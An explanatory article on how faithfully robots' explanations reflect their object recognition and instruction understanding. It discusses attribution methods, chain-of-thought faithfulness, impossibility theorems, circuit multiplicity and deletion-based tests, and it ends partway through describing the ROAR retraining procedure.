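# Whether robots can faithfully explain how they recognise objects and understand instructions, and how this is tested

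## What a faithful explanation is, and what a robot has to explain

Robots that work alongside people use neural networks to recognise objects and to work out what a person's words refer to. Their outputs come without readable reasons, so engineers add explanations, such as a spoken sentence or a picture with the important regions highlighted. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually produced the decision, which many explanations that sound right fail to do.

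*What's on Your Mind, NICO?* (Kerzel, Ambsdorf and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a scene. NICO, the Neuro-Inspired COmpanion, is a child-sized humanoid that the Knowledge Technology group at the University of Hamburg uses for research. A man asks it to hand over the lemon. NICO confirms the task, but then the lights in its face form a surprised expression, so he gathers that something has gone wrong. It tells him it cannot identify the lemon. He is sure there is one on the table, so he asks which objects it does recognise. NICO shows a visualisation on a separate screen and describes it aloud.

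That failed request involves two decisions. Object recognition determines which things the pixels show, and utterance understanding turns "hand me the lemon" into an object, a place and an action. A failure in either can look the same to an observer. *Integrating Intrinsic and Extrinsic Explainability* (Weber and Wermter, 2020) describes a version of this failure in which NICO has already grasped the wrong object, because it either misunderstood the command or misclassified the object. It is a position paper and reports no experiment on this point, but it notes a difference between explaining the two errors. A method that scores parts of the input could pick out the words in the command that counted most, and the robot could speak them. Applied to the camera image, the same method gives scores for pixels, which would not be useful to read aloud.

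In the lemon scene, the robot attributes its error to recognition. This is plausible because the detector that the Hamburg group trained for this task has trouble telling lemons from peaches. But a robot that gave the same stock apology after every failed grasp would also say this if it had misheard the request.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about language-processing software, gives the standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other.

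In one of the Hamburg user studies, two virtual NICOs played the board game Ultimate Tic-tac-toe. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning chose the moves, while hard-coded rules generated the reasons that one robot gave aloud. Kerzel and colleagues state that these reasons were plausible but not faithful. Such a reason may still be strategically sound. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that distinguishes a correct argument for an answer from a description of how the model arrived at it. "It is a lemon because it is yellow" is a good argument, but it is unfaithful if the network relied on the bowl that held the lemons in its training pictures.

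Conversely, an explanation can be faithful but hard to understand. A printout of every multiplication and addition between the camera image and the label "peach" would omit nothing, but no one could use it. A milder example, based on a remark by Weber and Wermter about sound, is a map of the frequencies that led a speech recogniser to recognise a particular word. The map might be perfectly accurate, yet only a specialist could interpret it.

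Any explanation that a person can understand has to leave out most of the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that no method will be strictly faithful, because an approximation must differ from the original somewhere and a determined critic will find where. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use.

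Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful. Someone who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model, so people's ratings measure only how plausible the explanation seems. Nor does an explanation's usefulness show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better at their task because the more plausible highlights would accompany the correct answers, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model did.

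That leaves indirect tests, and the same paper finds three assumptions underneath them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation should not jump when the light in the room changes slightly and the label stays the same.
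- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. One can then erase the part that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the decision changes.

Jacovi and Goldberg set these out without vouching for them, which is reasonable because two networks might both name every lemon correctly, one from colour and the other from outline. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, since the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model.

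### Two ways of building the robot

What a robot has to explain depends on its design. In a modular robot, speech recognition turns sound into text, a language component turns the text into a goal, an object detector labels the camera image, and a planner orders the actions. Kerzel and colleagues describe a modular architecture controlled by a symbolic program, such as a state machine (a list of situations with rules for moving between them). Engineers can query the program's state and knowledge directly, but the neural networks that handle sensing and movement are opaque.

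The messages between modules are readable, though, so careful logging can show where an error arose. After the lemon request fails, one can check whether the transcript contains the word "lemon" and whether the detector's list does. Explaining why the detector reported a peach is harder, because the answer lies inside a network.

*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure. Its home-assistance robot has a separate explainer for each of its four skills and for its task planner. A fixed template explains time-outs in speech, a causal model explains the skill of asking a person for help, and a language model explains navigation from the logs. When a user asks a question, a selector checks the last plan. If a skill failed, the selector sends the question to that skill's explainer; if nothing failed, a language model picks the most suitable explainer. The system chooses the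 explainer because people ask why the robot did not go to the kitchen without knowing that it contains a pose estimator. Across 180 combinations of scenario and question, the system named the root cause more often than the baselines and included fewer false statements.

That score compares an explanation with the known cause of a failure or a behaviour, so it is a sound check on where things went wrong. It is a weaker check on what happened inside any one network. Using language models to write the explanations adds another risk. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) points out that these models often lack information about the robot's internal states and can produce fluent text with no basis in those states.

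The other way to build a robot is to train a single network, a vision-language-action model (VLA), that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. A survey, *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), describes robot learning as increasingly converging on this design. Hochedel and Lalonde (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, who tried to get the open-source model OpenVLA to work on a real robot arm, explain how it operates:

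1. Two image encoders turn the camera picture into numerical features.
2. A small network projects those features into the space in which a language model represents words.
3. The language model, LLaMA 2 with seven billion parameters, processes the picture and the instruction together.
4. It outputs seven tokens, which stand for the change in the gripper's position and orientation and for whether it opens or closes.

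A language model normally produces text, so OpenVLA divides each dimension of movement into 256 steps and assigns each step one of the 256 least-used entries in the model's vocabulary. Software then converts the entries the model produces into motor commands.

This process never has to produce the label "lemon". Recognition and understanding happen in one computation, with no transcript or list of detections to consult afterwards. An explanation has to account for seven numbers. One can ask which words and image regions shifted them, or whether anything inside the network represents the lemon.

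Both designs are still in use. Love and colleagues argue that modular architectures remain essential, and cite object navigation, where modular systems do better than end-to-end ones in the real world. Some systems combine the two designs. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) gives the example of GR00T, which separates high-level reasoning from low-level control.

### The forms explanations take

Attribution, the oldest of the common forms, scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the scores make up a saliency map, which looks like a heat map. Kerzel and colleagues made one for a small network that converts a picture directly into six joint values for NICO's arm. They used Grad-CAM, which follows the gradient of an output back through the network to find the image regions that the output depends on. Grad-CAM handles one output at a time, so they chose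 the first shoulder joint. The map highlighted the object to grasp, but also a small red ball that had nothing to do with the task. They concluded that the network had not learned to ignore clutter, which would explain a bad grasp.

This is a reasonable reading, but the evidence for it is indirect. In a separate comparison, the average squared error in the joint values rose from about 0.038 to 0.098 when the pictures contained a red ball. However, the networks with the higher error were trained with the ball present, while the map came from a network trained without it. Nobody removed the ball from the picture to see whether that arm movement improved.

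A second approach looks inside the network for concepts or features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something a person could name. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) studies five VLAs and one robot model without language, ranging from 80 million to seven billion parameters, and changes their internal values. This type of work gets closer to the mechanism than a map of the input can. But someone still has to say what a feature means, and Weber and Wermter observe that methods that automatically discover visual concepts do not describe them in words.

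Explanations written as sentences after the decision are much easier for the listener to understand. Ambsdorf examines models in which one module answers a question about a picture and another, trained on explanations written by people, justifies the answer. In the model he studies, e-UG, the explaining module also receives the question and the predicted answer, so it can write a sensible explanation from those two alone, using little of what the answering module computed. People who rated the leading models of this kind generally found their explanations convincing, but these ratings measure plausibility.

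Finally, a model can write out its reasoning before it acts. This is called stated reasoning or chain of thought, and in robots it is called embodied chain of thought. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a VLA that turns a task such as sorting clothes into short written steps, for instance moving the gripper left towards the clothes, and then turns the steps into motion. The model made more progress on multi-step tasks this way. Its developers also claim a significant gain in interpretability and offer qualitative evidence for it. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) lists models that, instead of writing text, generate a picture of the next subgoal or convert the scene into symbols.

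Since the text comes first, it is tempting to assume that it caused the movement. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, show why this does not follow. Write *o* for what the robot observes, *z* for the text and *a* for the action. A model π that reasons first produces them with probability

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

The last factor contains *o* as well as *z*, so the camera image can affect the action directly, and the text may have no effect. Foutter and colleagues therefore distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model selects its action. In their example, a self-driving car meets a fallen tree, notes that the next lane is clear and changes lanes. If those reasons produced the manoeuvre, the car should drive straight on when the tree is removed from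 the image.

They also separate faithfulness from consistency, the agreement between what a model observes, writes and does. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model may compute its movement separately from its explanation and still produce an explanation that matches.

Written reasoning can also be too coarse to explain individual movements. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) note in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that one step of written reasoning can span many short sequences of movement and be only weakly tied to the one needed now. For example, "Pick up the lemon" describes the arm's whole movement, so it explains little about why the wrist has just turned.

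### Why a body makes a difference

A robot that misidentifies an object can grasp the wrong one, or something it should not touch, whereas the same mistake in photo-labelling software only produces a wrong label.

The input also keeps changing. Hochedel and Lalonde note that a VLA works in a closed loop: it predicts an action from the current image, carries it out and looks again. On their robot arm, the model gave promising results on recorded data but behaved unstably once it was in control, and they found that small inconsistencies in the data or the set-up could build up as it ran. An explanation computed for one image covers only one pass through that loop. Weber and Wermter have a related worry, that local explanations, which account for a single decision, don't guarantee that the robot will decide similarly in a similar situation. Predicting what the robot will do next is much of what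 a person working beside it needs.

That person is usually not an engineer. Kerzel and colleagues regard heat maps as a last resort in conversation, because they require an extra screen, interrupt the interaction and leave much to the viewer's interpretation. They recommend that the robot start with a facial expression or a sentence, and show a picture and explain it aloud only if those are not enough.

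These concerns shaped TRAIL (TRAnsparent, InterpretabLe Robots), a doctoral network that the European Commission is funding from March 2023 to February 2027. The Hamburg group behind NICO coordinates it, and the partners include the universities of Manchester and Naples and the manufacturer PAL Robotics. The network had ten doctoral candidates at the time of its first progress report, according to *TRAnsparent InterpretabLe robots*, the Commission's public record of the project on CORDIS.

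TRAIL's *Research* page divides the field into behaviour transparency, which concerns whether a user can intuitively grasp a robot's internal state and planned actions, and decision transparency, which concerns the reasoning and knowledge behind a decision. Its example of a decision transparency problem is an object classifier, a network that often cannot identify the features that led it to a label. Even where researchers know the reason, it is often unclear how to communicate it to the user. The example thus involves both faithfulness and communication, and solving one problem may not help with the other.

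Elsewhere, TRAIL calls the ability to question a robot's decisions paramount for earning users' trust. The hard-coded reasons in the board game show a problem with judging explanations by trust, because an explanation can make a good impression without describing the decision at all.

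## What can be proved about faithful explanations

Suppose a detector outputs "lemon" whenever an object is yellow or oval, and it is shown a lemon that is both. One way to test which cue produced the label is to remove each cue separately and score it by whether the output changes. If the lemon is painted blue, the detector still outputs "lemon" because of the shape. If it is carved into a yellow cube, the output is still "lemon" because of the colour, so both cues score 0.

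The Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint reward among players, assigns ½ to each cue. The calculation starts with neither cue, adds them one at a time and records how much each addition changes the output. Whichever cue is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each cue comes first in one of the two possible orders, so its average contribution is ½.

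Both sets of scores are correct. The removal scores show whether the label depends on one cue while the other stays in place, and the Shapley values divide the credit for the label between the cues. There is no single faithful attribution until someone chooses which of these to measure. The choice matters because a stricter detector, which requires an object to be both yellow and oval, also gives each cue a Shapley value of ½. Painting the lemon blue would change the stricter detector's output but not the original detector's, and the Shapley values don't show this difference.

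*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this point general. It is a position paper named after a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. It proposes that researchers state three things in advance: which questions about the network an explanation has to answer, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure errors. The best explanation *e* is then the one with the smallest average error *L* over the questions *q*:

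L(e) = average over q of D(the network's actual answer to q, the answer that e gives)

Here *D* is the chosen measure of error. With all of this fixed, finding the best explanation is an objective problem, although it may have several equally good solutions. For the lemon, suppose the admissible explanations are five simple rules and the questions are what the detector outputs when cues are missing:

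| Rule | Yellow and oval | Oval only | Yellow only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "lemon" | lemon | lemon | lemon | lemon |
| Yellow | lemon | no | lemon | no |
| Oval | lemon | lemon | no | no |
| Yellow and oval | lemon | no | no | no |
| Yellow or oval | lemon | lemon | lemon | no |

The intact lemon is compatible with all five rules. Removing one cue at a time eliminates three of them, but a detector that calls everything a lemon would still pass. A single rule remains only after both cues are also removed together.

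### Attribution and random guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that widely used attribution methods have a similar problem with realistic networks. Their theorem covers methods that meet two conditions:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline, such as a black image or the training data.
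- **Linearity.** If the model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would have received if its function were the whole model.

SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, meets both. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient of the output along a path from the baseline to the input.

The user in the theorem wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves a little, for example whether the "lemon" score rises or falls as the fruit gets yellower. The user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two candidate behaviours. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Whatever rule the user applies to the scores,

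specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so it already reaches this limit.

The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes inputs outside the small range the user is asking about. It further assumes that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it, as ordinary neural networks can.

A single feature, such as yellowness on a scale from 0 to 1, is enough to show how the proof works. If the baseline is 0 and a fruit has a yellowness of 0.8, completeness fixes the score as f(0.8) − f(0), where f is the detector's output. Two detectors that output 0.1 at the baseline and 0.9 for the fruit therefore both get a score of 0.8, even if one's output is rising at the fruit's yellowness and the other's is falling. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because one can construct models that depend on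 yellowness alone. For any score and any local behaviour, some model has both. A positive score therefore does not imply that more yellow raises the output, and a score of zero does not imply that yellow is irrelevant.

This result describes the worst case, which a network trained on real data might never resemble. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used explanation methods to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based on local changes sometimes did much better on tables of data, but were no better than guessing on the three image datasets.

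The image experiments have limited relevance to robots because each feature was a single pixel, whereas a person wants to know about whole objects, such as the lemon or the bowl. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments did not test whether scores for whole regions perform as badly in trained networks. The paper also did not examine Grad-CAM, the method that the Hamburg group applied to NICO's arm.

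The theorem leaves several options open. If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behaviour. The gradient reliably shows whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, one can alter the input and run the model again. Suppose the output cannot change faster than a known rate *L*. The paper's test looks for a change of at least ε in the output when one feature moves by up to δ. With *n* random queries it never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

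1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, five queries give 92% for one feature. For ten pixels that may change together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries for a little over 90%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so a guarantee is available only for a narrow question.

### Whether a separate explanation has to be wrong

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, whatever method produces them. These are explanations computed for a trained model that was not designed to supply them. Rudin treats such an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were completely faithful, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box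 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell when it is wrong has no reason to trust any particular explanation.

Rudin adds that even an imitation with nearly identical predictions may use different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS may have used only those. Rudin suggests calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

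The COMPAS case also exposes a gap in the first argument. If two models can make the same predictions but compute them differently, an explanation could match every output of a network without being identical to it. For example, a network with a million weights could learn exactly the lemon rule. "Yellow or oval" would then predict the network's label for every object and be much shorter. Rudin's reasoning implies that one should discard the network and keep the rule, which is good advice if yellowness and ovalness are available as inputs. But a robot starts from a camera image and still needs a network to extract them.

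The argument also applies only to explanations meant to cover the whole model. The statement "The detector would still have output 'lemon' if this fruit had been blue" describes one object and one change. It can be exactly true, and a tester can check it by painting the fruit blue and running the detector again.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against strict faithfulness on the grounds that an explanation loses information and so must deviate from the model somewhere. Their argument has the same weakness, because an incomplete statement need not be false. The sentence about the blue fruit, for example, omits nearly everything the detector does.

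Their proposal to grade faithfulness is more useful. They suggest grading it by model and task, since a method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. They also suggest grading it by region of the input space, down to single inputs.

Only grading faithfulness by input addresses Rudin's complaint about the unreliable 10%, because an overall score of 90% doesn't identify which explanations mislead. Grading by input could show that a robot's explanations hold for single fruits on a bare table but fail in clutter. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the formal criteria as a challenge to the field. The theorem about attribution implies that a score must also specify which question the explanation should answer, because SHAP values can be perfectly accurate as shares of credit and still be useless for predicting what a change to the input will do.

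Rudin proposes building models that people can read directly. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be verified with the same tests as any other claim. Researchers made that claim about attention weights, which determine how much a network draws on each part of its input, but later work cast doubt on it. The warning applies equally to concept-based models, which compute human-readable concepts before predicting a label.

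### Whether a network has one mechanism

The argument so far has assumed that a network's computation has one correct description. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a study in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks into readable algorithms. They trained networks small enough to let them search every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

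Researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still produce the right outputs when the rest is deleted. They found 85 that made no errors. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total for a network that computes one bit.

They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They checked each match with activation patching, which replaces a network's internal values in one run with those from another. They tested whether the network's output then changed as the algorithm's would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

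Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit-based explanations from 38 to 910,000. More than one explanation remained even when only the simplest were kept. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates, which is mildly encouraging for networks that must perform many tasks. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

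They acknowledge that toy networks may be a special case. Work from 2026 studies language models, which are closer to robots because a VLA such as OpenVLA contains one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour almost exactly. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of a network that some very different ones must produce nearly the same final values. If the decision's margin is large enough, the remaining difference does not change the decision.

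How often this happens in practice seems to depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If vision networks behave similarly, a robot that is unsure whether an object is a lemon or a peach will be more likely to have several circuits that could explain its answer, and people are likely to want an explanation in such cases.

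Separately trained networks can also behave identically while using different mechanisms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 small networks trained to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, all of which reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A method that explains two such networks differently may therefore be right about both. The result also counts against the first assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified behind tests of faithfulness, that models with the same predictions reason in the same way.

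Some of the variety comes from how researchers search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes two kinds of patching. Noising corrupts one component in a normal run, and denoising restores one component in a corrupted run. In a circuit with parallel routes, like the lemon detector, noising finds only the output, whereas denoising finds every component. Corrupting the colour signal doesn't change the label, because shape still supports it. When both signals are corrupted, restoring colour brings the label back.

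*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) constructs a network with the opposite trap. For inputs *x* between 0 and 1, each of its three hidden units outputs *x*, and the network computes

v₁ − v₂ + v₃ = x − x + x = x

Deleting v₁ or v₃ gives 0, and deleting v₂ gives 2x. Every unit therefore looks necessary, and a search that removes one unit at a time stops without removing any. But v₁ and v₂ cancel, so v₃ alone would have given the right output.

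*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so it matters which one a researcher reports.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more extreme result. To match a network to an algorithm, researchers use a map that translates the network's internal values into the algorithm's variables. If the map may be arbitrarily complicated, then any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task perfectly. The proof assumes that:

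- the possible inputs are countable, as digital images are;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every layer can still lead to every output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The theorem proves only that a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in experiments, by training them on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The models could not do this, yet the maps matched their internal values to an algorithm for the task with 100% accuracy. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the internal values, the match was close to perfect only when the model was fully trained. A match is therefore informative only if the map is restricted to simple forms, and there is no agreed way to decide how simple it should be.

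Researchers also need to specify the level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves that if they don't, having the same interpretation means only having the same outputs.

These results weaken claims of the form "this is how the robot recognises lemons", but they do not make every explanation arbitrary. Researchers can still test whether the label changes when someone takes away the bowl, and the result is the same whichever circuit they prefer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, asking more discriminating questions to narrow them down, and running the same analysis on a randomised network to see whether an explanation appears there too.

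### When written reasoning causes the action

A robot that writes out its reasoning offers a more definite question, since the steps are on the page and one can ask whether they cause the movement. Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness in these terms. Their driving model writes three steps: z₁ describes the scene, z₂ justifies a manoeuvre and z₃ names it. In a faithful model, they propose, each stage depends only on the one before:

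π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

Unlike in the general formula for a reasoning model, the camera image can influence the action here only by way of the text.

The definition itself is about interventions. Suppose someone overwrites step *k* with a different text z′ₖ, and the model writes the remaining steps from there. Then the model is faithful if

p(a | do(zₖ = z′ₖ), o, earlier steps) = E[ p(a | z₃) ]

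where "do" marks a value that someone has set by hand, and *E* is the average over the steps that the model writes after the change. The overwritten step must change the action through the later steps and by no other route. If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, even though the image called for staying in lane. Statisticians call a variable that transmits an effect in this way a mediator.

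This strict definition is hard for robots to meet. "Move left" does not specify how many centimetres, so a robot arm has to use the image again to reach the lemon, which already makes its reasoning unfaithful. A workable definition for robots would have to require that the choice of object or direction come from the text, but allow details such as distance to come from the image. That makes faithfulness a matter of degree again.

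Training a model directly on such interventions is generally impractical, so Foutter and colleagues derive a condition that one can check from ordinary outputs. They compare five pairs: the image with the scene description, the description with the justification, the justification with the named manoeuvre, and the actual trajectory with both the manoeuvre and the justification. For each pair (u, v), R(u, v) is 1 if the two are consistent and 0 if not. The consistency of the whole trace is the product of the five values, so one mismatch makes it 0.

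Their proposition is that a faithful model always scores 1, provided that R is an oracle that never misjudges a pair. The proof goes as follows:

1. In a faithful model, each step arises from the step before it, so the oracle finds neighbouring steps consistent.
2. The only pair that skips a step is the justification and the trajectory. The justification affects the trajectory only through the named manoeuvre, so what the trajectory contains is still traceable to the justification, and the oracle accepts this pair too.
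3. All five values are 1, so their product is 1.

Consistency is therefore necessary for faithfulness, but the test depends on the oracle's criterion for consistency. In the proof, two stages are consistent if one derives from the other. A practical checker compares their meanings, which can give a different result. Suppose a robot mistakes a peach for a lemon, writes "there is a lemon on the left" and reaches for the peach because of that sentence. The text caused the action, so it is faithful as an explanation of the error. But a checker that compares the text with the image will report an inconsistency, so using it to test faithfulness can reject faithful explanations of mistakes.

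The converse of the proposition is false, as Foutter and colleagues note, because a robot can choose its action without using the text. One part of its network might process an image of the table and write "the lemon is on the left, so move left", while another part steers the arm left directly from the pixels. All five comparisons would succeed, but if someone changed the text to "move right", the arm would still go left.

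Overwriting the text exposes this bypass, but the lemon problem arises when the text and the image are each enough to determine the action. Suppose the arm moves left if either one indicates left, and both do. Changing only the text has no effect, so the reasoning fails the test, even though the same text would have moved the arm left with the camera covered.

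## Testing explanations of classifiers by removing or planting evidence

Researchers can test an explanation of how a robot classified a camera image by hiding the part of the image that the explanation cites and running the classifier again, much as they can test a robot's written reasoning by overwriting it. If the label "lemon" came from the fruit and not from the bowl, hiding the fruit should lower the label's probability more than hiding the bowl. Researchers have built several tests on this idea. They have also scrambled networks to see whether the explanations change, and made pictures in which they know in advance where the evidence is.

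### How Grad-CAM and LIME work

Grad-CAM, the method behind the heat map for NICO's arm, uses values from inside the network. The late layers of an image classifier contain a stack of feature maps, coarse grids of perhaps 7 by 7 cells, each of which records where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Write *F* for the score of the class in question and Aₖ(i, j) for the value of feature map *k* in row *i* and column *j*. The calculation, as Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues set it out in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), has two steps:

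αₖ = average over all cells of ∂F / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j))

The weight αₖ measures how strongly the class score responds to pattern *k*. For each cell, the map multiplies each pattern's value by its weight and adds the results. In an invented example, a yellow pattern has a weight of 0.5 for "lemon" and a wood-grain pattern has a weight of −0.2. A cell on the fruit with a yellow value of 2 and no wood gets 0.5 × 2 = 1. A cell on the table with a wood value of 3 and no yellow gets −0.2 × 3 = −0.6, which the second step turns into 0. Software then stretches the small grid to the size of the photograph, so the maps look smooth.

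LIME needs only the classifier's output. It divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with different patches hidden, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear formula to the results:

probability ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here zᵢ is 1 if patch *i* is visible and 0 if not, and the weights *w* are the explanation.

A linear formula cannot express every decision, though. Suppose a detector gives "lemon" a probability of 0.9 if it can see the fruit or the bowl, and 0.1 if it can see neither. An ordinary least-squares fit to the four combinations gives w₀ = 0.3 and a weight of 0.4 for each patch. The formula then predicts 0.7 with one patch visible and an impossible 1.1 for the intact picture. A user who relied on the weights would wrongly expect removing the bowl from the intact picture to lower the probability.

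The two methods also differ in speed. Nishankar and colleagues measured about 27 milliseconds per picture for Grad-CAM and about 1.5 seconds for LIME. Occlusion, which slides a grey square across the picture and records the drop in probability at each position, would cause a long delay in a conversation with a robot because it took 11 seconds.

### Deleting the cited evidence

For text, two widely used scores come from ERASER, a benchmark for language models that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. As Ambsdorf describes them, comprehensiveness is the probability that the model's answer loses when the cited words disappear, and sufficiency is the probability it loses when only the cited words remain:

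comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the cited part)

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(cited part alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

Suppose someone tells a robot to "bring the red mug from the left shelf". The left shelf holds a red mug and a blue one, and the right shelf holds another red mug. With the full instruction, the robot's network gives the correct mug a probability of 0.90. The table compares three explanations of that choice, using invented numbers.

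| Words cited | p without them | Comprehensiveness | p with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red", "left" | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| "red" | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| "bring", "shelf" | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

The explanation that cites "red" and "left" does best on both scores. "Red" matters, but on its own it leaves two candidates. "Bring" and "shelf" contribute almost nothing.

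The scores depend on the scene as well as on the network. If the robot had to choose only between a red mug on the left and a blue mug on the right, either "red" or "left" would be enough to identify the red mug. Citing "red" alone would then give a comprehensiveness of about 0, as with the painted lemon, because "left" would still identify the mug. The scores also depend on the explanation's length. An explanation that cites the whole instruction gets a perfect sufficiency of 0, so a fair comparison needs explanations of equal length.

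A heat map ranks every pixel, so testers usually remove pixels a few at a time. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes two such tests. The deletion test starts with the intact picture and replaces the highest-ranked pixels first with a neutral baseline, recording the class score at each step until only the baseline is left. The insertion test starts with the baseline and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. The scores from each test form a curve, and the result is the area under it. A good map has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

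For example, suppose a tester removes 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the pixels in the order given by one map, and the probability of "lemon" is 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. With another map's order, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Joining the points with straight lines gives areas under the curves of 0.25 and 0.55, so the first map does better because its area is smaller.

Unlike a word, which can be left out of a sentence, a removed part of a picture must be replaced with something. The tester must choose black, grey or a blur, and decide how large the holes are. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, says that both choices affect the result, as does whether the tester tracks the class the network predicted or the correct one. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) says that networks whose probabilities mean different things produce curves that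 cannot be compared directly, so it rescales their areas.

Even with all these settings fixed, the test may not show whether a map answers the user's question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) notes that insertion and deletion don't measure whether a map distinguishes one class from a similar one. NICO's detector confuses lemons with peaches, and its user would want to know why it chose one label over the other. A map that marks the whole fruit would pass a deletion test for either label without explaining that choice.

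### Pictures with holes, and retraining

A more basic objection to deletion is that a photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network's score may fall sharply because the picture looks strange, whether or not the missing pixels mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained network fell from about 77% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached about 64%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the first network had failed largely because it had not been trained on such pictures.

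Their remedy is ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain. It works as follows:

1. Compute a heat map for every picture in the training and test sets.
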